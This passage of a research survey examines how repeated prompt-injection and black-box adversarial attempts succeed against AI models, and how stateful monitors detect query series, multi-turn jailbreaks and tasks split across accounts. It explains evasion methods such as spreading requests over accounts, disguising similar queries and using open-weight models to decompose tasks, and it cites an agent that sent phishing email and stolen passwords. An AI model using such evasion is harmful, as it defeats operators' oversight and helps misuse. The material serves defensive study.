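|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate falls behind as the Best-of-N curves do, presumably because some injections rarely work. If the share of failures kept shrinking as it did between 10 and 100 attempts, the success rate would reach about 79% at 1,000 attempts.

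The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate figures for different uses of the model. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, so the setting evidently mattered more than the safeguards.

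Attacks succeeded less often against later models. In a general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In 129 test scenarios for browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The 15-attempt figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, so it's unclear how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from the models rather than a different test.

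In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how injection success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta gave rates by number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat and a higher one for those that arrive through tools and outside content. A low single-attempt rate is hard to interpret without the rates for repeated attempts. A 2% success rate stays at 2% after a hundred attempts if the attack always works in a few scenarios and never in the others, but rises to 87% if it works 2% of the time in every scenario.

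When n independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That bound is 2.3% after 129 failed attempts and 0.05% after 6,000. At 0.05%, an attacker would still have even odds of at least one success within about 1,400 more attempts. The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones that failed. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 failed attempts against a live assistant, accepts that training has made injections much harder. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

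## Can a defender judge a series of queries instead of each query alone?

Repeated attempts favour the attacker as long as nobody notices the failures, but an operator often could notice a black-box attack from the pattern of its queries. An attacker who can't see a model's gradient has to estimate it, usually by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one image and comparing the answers. Each version looks like an ordinary photograph, but honest users rarely send a thousand near-copies of the same picture. Researchers call a defence stateful if it stores past queries and compares new ones with them, and stateless if it judges each query alone.

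### Fifty nearest neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early defence of this kind for an image classifier. It works in four steps:

1. A small neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, trained so that a photograph and a slightly rotated or brightened copy get similar numbers.
2. The system stores these numbers under the user's account.
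3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from that account and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, closes the account and clears the record.

Chen and his co-authors set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Two standard attacks eventually succeeded on every image, but the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms per image, and NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms. If an attacker loses an account with every alarm, altering one picture takes hundreds or thousands of accounts. Both attacks set off one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows, because the system needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts collecting them again after each alarm.

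Attacks that disguised the similarity between queries did better. The most effective one succeeded on 76% of images and set off 97 alarms on average. If an attacker loses an account with each alarm, that is still an obstacle, but only if accounts are hard to get.

### One record for all users

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their system, Blacklight, therefore keeps a single record for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts.

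Blacklight compares millions of images quickly by giving each one a fingerprint. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Blacklight rounds them coarsely, which removes very faint changes, and puts them in a row. It then slides a 20-value window along the row one step at a time, producing 3,053 overlapping pieces. A hash function converts each piece into a number from which nobody can work out the original colours, and the top 50 in numerical order become the fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any stored fingerprint.

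Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 pieces, so on average it replaces only 50 × 20/3,053 ≈ 0.3 of the numbers in the fingerprint. Unrelated photographs have almost no numbers in common. These are the results for five attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Median queries needed without a defence | Average queries before the first alarm | Attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, seeing scores | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4% |
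| NES, seeing labels only | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4% |
| Boundary | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8% |
| ECO | 760 | 2 | 99.6% |
| HSJA | 957 | 6 | 96.4% |

Blacklight detected every attack on all four datasets in the study, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. (On handwritten digits this means less, because four of the five attacks usually failed to finish in 100,000 queries even without a defence.)

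In the same test, attackers beat the older defence 78 to 100% of the time, and it flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, which matches the earlier figure of one alarm per 51 queries. An attacker who can continue from another account after an alarm therefore loses only one query in 51.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that later adaptive attacks defeated four stateful defences, including both of these, with success rates of almost 100% on several datasets. Earlier attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best of the four. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes examining the whole network of related queries instead of only the closest matches, and reports more robust detection than Blacklight's.

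Any such system also has to decide how similar queries can be before it flags them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection rates and analyses how detection trades off against false alarms. Some honest users will always send queries similar enough to be flagged. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for hours.

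### The arithmetic of monitoring

A monitor can be bad at judging single queries and still catch most attackers. Suppose it flags 5% of attack queries, independently of each other. An attacker who needs a hundred queries avoids every flag with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the monitor catches about 99.4% of such attackers. False alarms accumulate in the same way for honest users. The last column assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, the rate Chen and his co-authors chose.

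| Queries sent | Attackers flagged at least once | Honest users flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically all | over 99.9% |

A business that sends 10,000 queries is almost certain to lose its account if one flag is enough to close it. The problem is worse when attackers are rare. If a million accounts send 100 queries each and 100 of those accounts belong to attackers, the monitor flags 99 attackers and about 95,000 honest users.

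Waiting for more evidence helps a great deal. If the operator acts only after three flags in a block of 100 queries, it catches 88 of the 100 attackers and wrongly acts against about 150 honest users. The business with 10,000 queries then has a 1.5% chance of losing its account.

These figures assume that flags are independent, and often they aren't. The security camera's false alarms come all at once, so a three-flag rule wouldn't protect its owner from them. An attacker's queries can also resemble each other, so the monitor may flag all of them or none. If one attacker in twenty sends only suspicious-looking queries and the other nineteen send only ordinary-looking ones, the monitor still flags 5% of attack queries, but it catches only 5% of attackers, however many queries they send.

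Monitoring also changes what an attacker gains from persistence. Take an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, against a monitor that blocks 5% of attempts and closes the account each time. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

Without a monitor, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within a thousand attempts. With the monitor, the chance of success is 16% for one account and 82% for ten, so the attacker is limited by the number of accounts rather than the number of attempts.

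### Judging a whole conversation

A person can seek harmful output from a chatbot gradually, through messages that each look acceptable to a guard model that judges one prompt at a time. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) describes a network that reads a conversation in order and carries a running summary from one message to the next. The network detected attacks spread over several messages with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two guard models that judge each message separately.

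Results like this need to be checked for the effect of conversation length. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) predicted attacks from the path that a conversation takes through a model's representation of meaning. Its classifiers were nearly perfect, but most of their accuracy came from counting the messages. A detector that has learned that attacks are long will do well on a benchmark where they are long, but it will also flag honest people who talk to a chatbot for an hour. Predictions from the opening messages alone were still better than chance and more reliable than ordinary guardrails.

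A correct alarm may also come too late. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that much safety testing still scores single messages, and proposes measuring the time to detection. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, did something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. In one of their roughly 6,200 simulated transcripts, the agent agrees at message 25 to send a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. An alarm at message 71 would be too late to prevent this, but at message 1 there is no evidence yet to justify an alarm.

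Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups and counted a monitor as successful only if its first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completed the goal. On harmful tasks that the user had split into innocent-looking requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95, but that score counts alarms anywhere in the transcript. All the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm within the required period.

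### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Split requests are hard to detect because each part may be harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-protected models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly and about half when the attacker split them up. A guard model that judged the parts one at a time did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUROC to 0.76.

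In the next experiment, the system monitored users instead of individual prompts. It kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts so far and had a language model read them together. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the smaller trained guard model, AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent, because harmless messages can't displace the suspicious ones.

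Even so, mixing in many harmless queries increased false alarms considerably. This is probably partly because even an honest user's 30 worst prompts look worse when picked from 400 than from 40. Large bags of instances cause false alarms under maximum pooling in the same way.

### One task, many accounts

Monitoring each user separately fails if the attacker spreads the parts of an attack over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets, and separate software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

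The researchers' own monitor tries to do this during the attack. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then clusters the request with similar ones from all accounts. Once a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The researchers tested the system by splitting hacking exercises into separate requests and hiding them in a large stream of harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

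| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | each conversation alone | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | clusters across accounts | 81 to 87% | 2.4 to 3.1% |
| 100 | each conversation alone | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | clusters across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Clustering helps at both levels of traffic, but false refusals are still a problem. A defender with a 1.5% false refusal rate would refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and real attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

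Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and his co-authors say a determined attacker can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why a more sophisticated monitor may not be enough. Three new accounts might each ask for one component of a harmful program. They could belong to one attacker who will assemble the components, or to three unrelated programmers. If the requests are identical in both cases, no monitor that receives only the requests can distinguish between them.

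The monitor can therefore stop the attacker only by refusing honest people who want the same component. If each request gets one attempt and honest users also arrive through new accounts, the lowest attack success rate that a monitor can guarantee for every task is

1 − B/D

where B is the number of honest requests it refuses and D the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same components, for which D is 1,998. A monitor that may refuse 1% of the honest requests, or 114, can't push the success rate below 94%.

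The defender does much better if honest users return under recognisable identities while the attacker's accounts are new. An ideal monitor can then stop every attack and refuse only 0.8% of honest requests. That advantage shrinks when refused users may try again. By the same calculation, the attacker then succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues also adapted the clustering monitor to their test, where it stopped no attacks. This is compatible with the earlier result because the tests differed. Brown and his co-authors hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks and accepted more false refusals, while Sun and colleagues compared each attack request with honest requests for the same thing. Which result is the better guide depends on how often such honest requests occur in real traffic, which cannot be determined from public data.

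### Storage, privacy and open weights

Image queries are easy to store. Chen and his co-authors calculated that a user sending 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would produce 5.5 gigabytes of records, which would cost about 14 cents a month to store. Blacklight needs about two gigabytes per million queries. Language-model monitoring takes more computation because a model has to process the evidence, but the clustering system uses a model for this so rarely that the delay is negligible for about 99% of requests.

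Protecting users' privacy is harder. The image defences can store lists of numbers or hashes instead of the pictures, and Blacklight deletes its records every day. Its designers estimate that even the fastest attack they tested would take about three years if the attacker waited for the next deletion after each rejection. A harmful task split into six requests leaves much less evidence than an image attack, so an operator has to keep records for longer. A judge that looks for a common purpose also needs the text itself. Stronger identity checks would help link accounts, but Sun and colleagues note that such checks make access harder for honest users.

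Monitoring queries doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can run them privately, where no operator sees the queries. Open-weight models also weaken the monitoring of closed ones, because a perturbation built on a downloaded model may transfer to the closed model on the first try, leaving no series to detect. Chen and his co-authors suggest also training the classifier on perturbations made against other models. In their test, this cut its error rate under two transferred attacks from 59% and 74% to about 15%, but nearly doubled its error rate on unaltered images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

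The same gap exists when an attacker splits up a request. In the 2025 experiments by Brown and colleagues, a weak open-weight model on the attacker's own computer divided the question into parts and assembled the answer from the replies, so the operator of the stronger model saw only the parts.
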